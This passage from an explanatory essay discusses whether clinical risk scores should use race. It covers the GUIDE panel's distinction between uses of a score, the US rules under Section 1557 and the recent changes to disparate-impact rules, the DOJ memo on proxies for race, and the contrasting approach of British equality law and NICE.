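For the 200 patients, this distinction means that the appropriate adjustment depends on the treatment. If the flag leads to a conversation about a cheap drug, the race-based estimate might be acceptable where nothing better exists, since a White patient with the same result can still ask for the drug. If the flag leads to one of 70 nursing places, the same estimate excludes 20 White patients who had trouble getting care, and the case for measuring access first is much stronger.

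GUIDE's distinction is hard to apply because one number often serves both purposes. Doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to discuss drug doses with a patient and to decide when that patient can start accumulating waiting time on a transplant list. The distinction would be easier to apply if health systems recorded which decisions each score was meant for and rechecked the score before using it for other decisions.

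The panel also acknowledged that two common ideas of non-discrimination conflict. Anticlassification means that an organisation should not treat people differently because of their race. Antisubordination means that it should not act in ways that keep a disadvantaged group disadvantaged, even if avoiding this requires taking race into account. US law has recently moved towards anticlassification.

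### The law in the United States

The US rule that deals most directly with risk scores is 45 CFR 92.210, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. As of July 2026, the text in the government's online code of regulations (the eCFR) bars organisations from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". Organisations must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

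The definition covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. According to the National Law Review, regulators judging whether a hospital has made reasonable efforts can consider whether it has a process for evaluating its tools, such as asking the developer or reading the medical literature.

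The rule does not ban race as an input or require hospitals to look for inputs or targets that stand in for race. A hospital would have to identify the cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied because it used age and sex, but checking for those inputs would not reveal the cost target that caused the racial gap. The general ban on discrimination would still apply.

In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that it was still enforcing the race provisions of the Section 1557 regulations after a court struck down the parts on gender identity (HHS, 2026). The department has also put a new Section 1557 proposal on its agenda. Before the text was public, the Center for Reproductive Rights expected the proposal to deal with sex discrimination.

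Federal policy on unintended discrimination has changed more. A neutral rule has a "disparate impact" when it unintentionally puts a group at a disadvantage. A 2025 executive order sought to end liability for disparate impact as far as possible, and that December the Department of Justice (2025) removed such liability from its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money. HHS did the same in July 2026. It said the old provisions had encouraged "racial balancing", and that it would still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

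According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, the July rule also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race so that a programme would reach groups it was not adequately serving. The reasoning behind Utah's extra points for COVID-19 treatment was similar. LeadingAge adds that the changes apply only to Title VI, and that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already stopped individuals from suing under Title VI over disparate impact.

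In *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the National Health Law Program objects that discriminatory effects in health care will now be harder to identify and remedy. Risk scores illustrate the problem, since a developer who designs one to predict cost rarely means to disadvantage anyone. Section 1557 relies on Title VI's enforcement procedures for race discrimination, so it is unclear how far § 92.210 still applies to a tool that unintentionally harms a group.

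Replacing race with another measure does not remove the legal risk, because the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), a memo from the attorney general, also covers proxies for race. According to Thompson Grants' *DOJ Memo Defines Federal Stance On Unlawful Discrimination*, neutral criteria such as geographic targeting are unlawful under the memo if an organisation designs or applies them to favour or disfavour people with a protected characteristic. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DOJ Issued New Guidance on Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) notes that the memo's suggested practices are non-binding and that its list of suspect criteria in hiring includes socioeconomic status.

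Intent is therefore central, as the law firm Pillsbury also emphasises. Suppose two hospitals add travel time to the same score. One has records showing that patients with long journeys arrive sicker than their test results suggest. At the other, someone wrote in an email that adding travel time will raise the Black share of enrolled patients to 30%. Their scores could be identical, but under the memo the second hospital would be at much greater legal risk.

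These federal positions probably push health systems away from using race and towards changing what the score predicts or measuring access to care, provided they can show that the aim is to find ill people. They also weaken the incentive to audit a score, because hospitals have less to fear from an accidental disparity than they did before 2025 and take on a new risk if they use race to correct one.

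### A contrast with Britain

British law still covers unintended effects. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can show it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The act also allows proportionate steps to overcome a disadvantage connected with ethnicity, and public bodies must consider equality in their decisions.

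NICE, which issues guidelines for the health service in England, recommends the QRISK heart risk calculator, which uses both ethnicity and deprivation, but in 2021 it stopped recommending an ethnic adjustment to estimates of kidney function. Neither decision required NICE to take a general position on whether race should be used in medicine.

### What the camps disagree about

Part of the dispute is whether race measures access to care well enough to justify using it. It doesn't for individuals. In a group with equal numbers of Black and White people and the rates of poor access found in All of Us, guessing from race alone who had trouble getting care would be right just over 55% of the time, the same as guessing that everyone had trouble. Race can still improve a score's average predictions, as it clearly does in the breast cancer data, but it does so because it carries information about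 many things besides access. Defenders of using race in those scores would therefore have a stronger case if they didn't base it on access.

The camps also differ in how soon they expect better data. A better measurement, such as cystatin C, can make a race term mostly unnecessary, and patients' own reports of their illnesses improved the diabetes model more than a simple marker of access did. Someone who expects such data soon has little reason to accept the use of race in the meantime.

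Medicare stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information in July 2025, according to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026). Leaving race out of Medicare's death-rate calculations could make thousands of dialysis centres look better or worse with no change in their care. Missing data should concern supporters of race-blind scores as much as anyone, because a hospital that doesn't record race can't check whether its score works equally well for all racial groups.

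Even with better data, people would still disagree about what equal treatment means. Some think two patients with the same test results should get the same score. Others think two equally ill patients should, even if one has less in their medical record. If access explained the whole gap between the 200 patients, both sides could accept a score that measured access. If some of the gap remained unexplained, the first side would have to accept an estimate it knew was too low for one group, and the second would have to accept race as the reason that only one of two patients with the same blood test result got a place.
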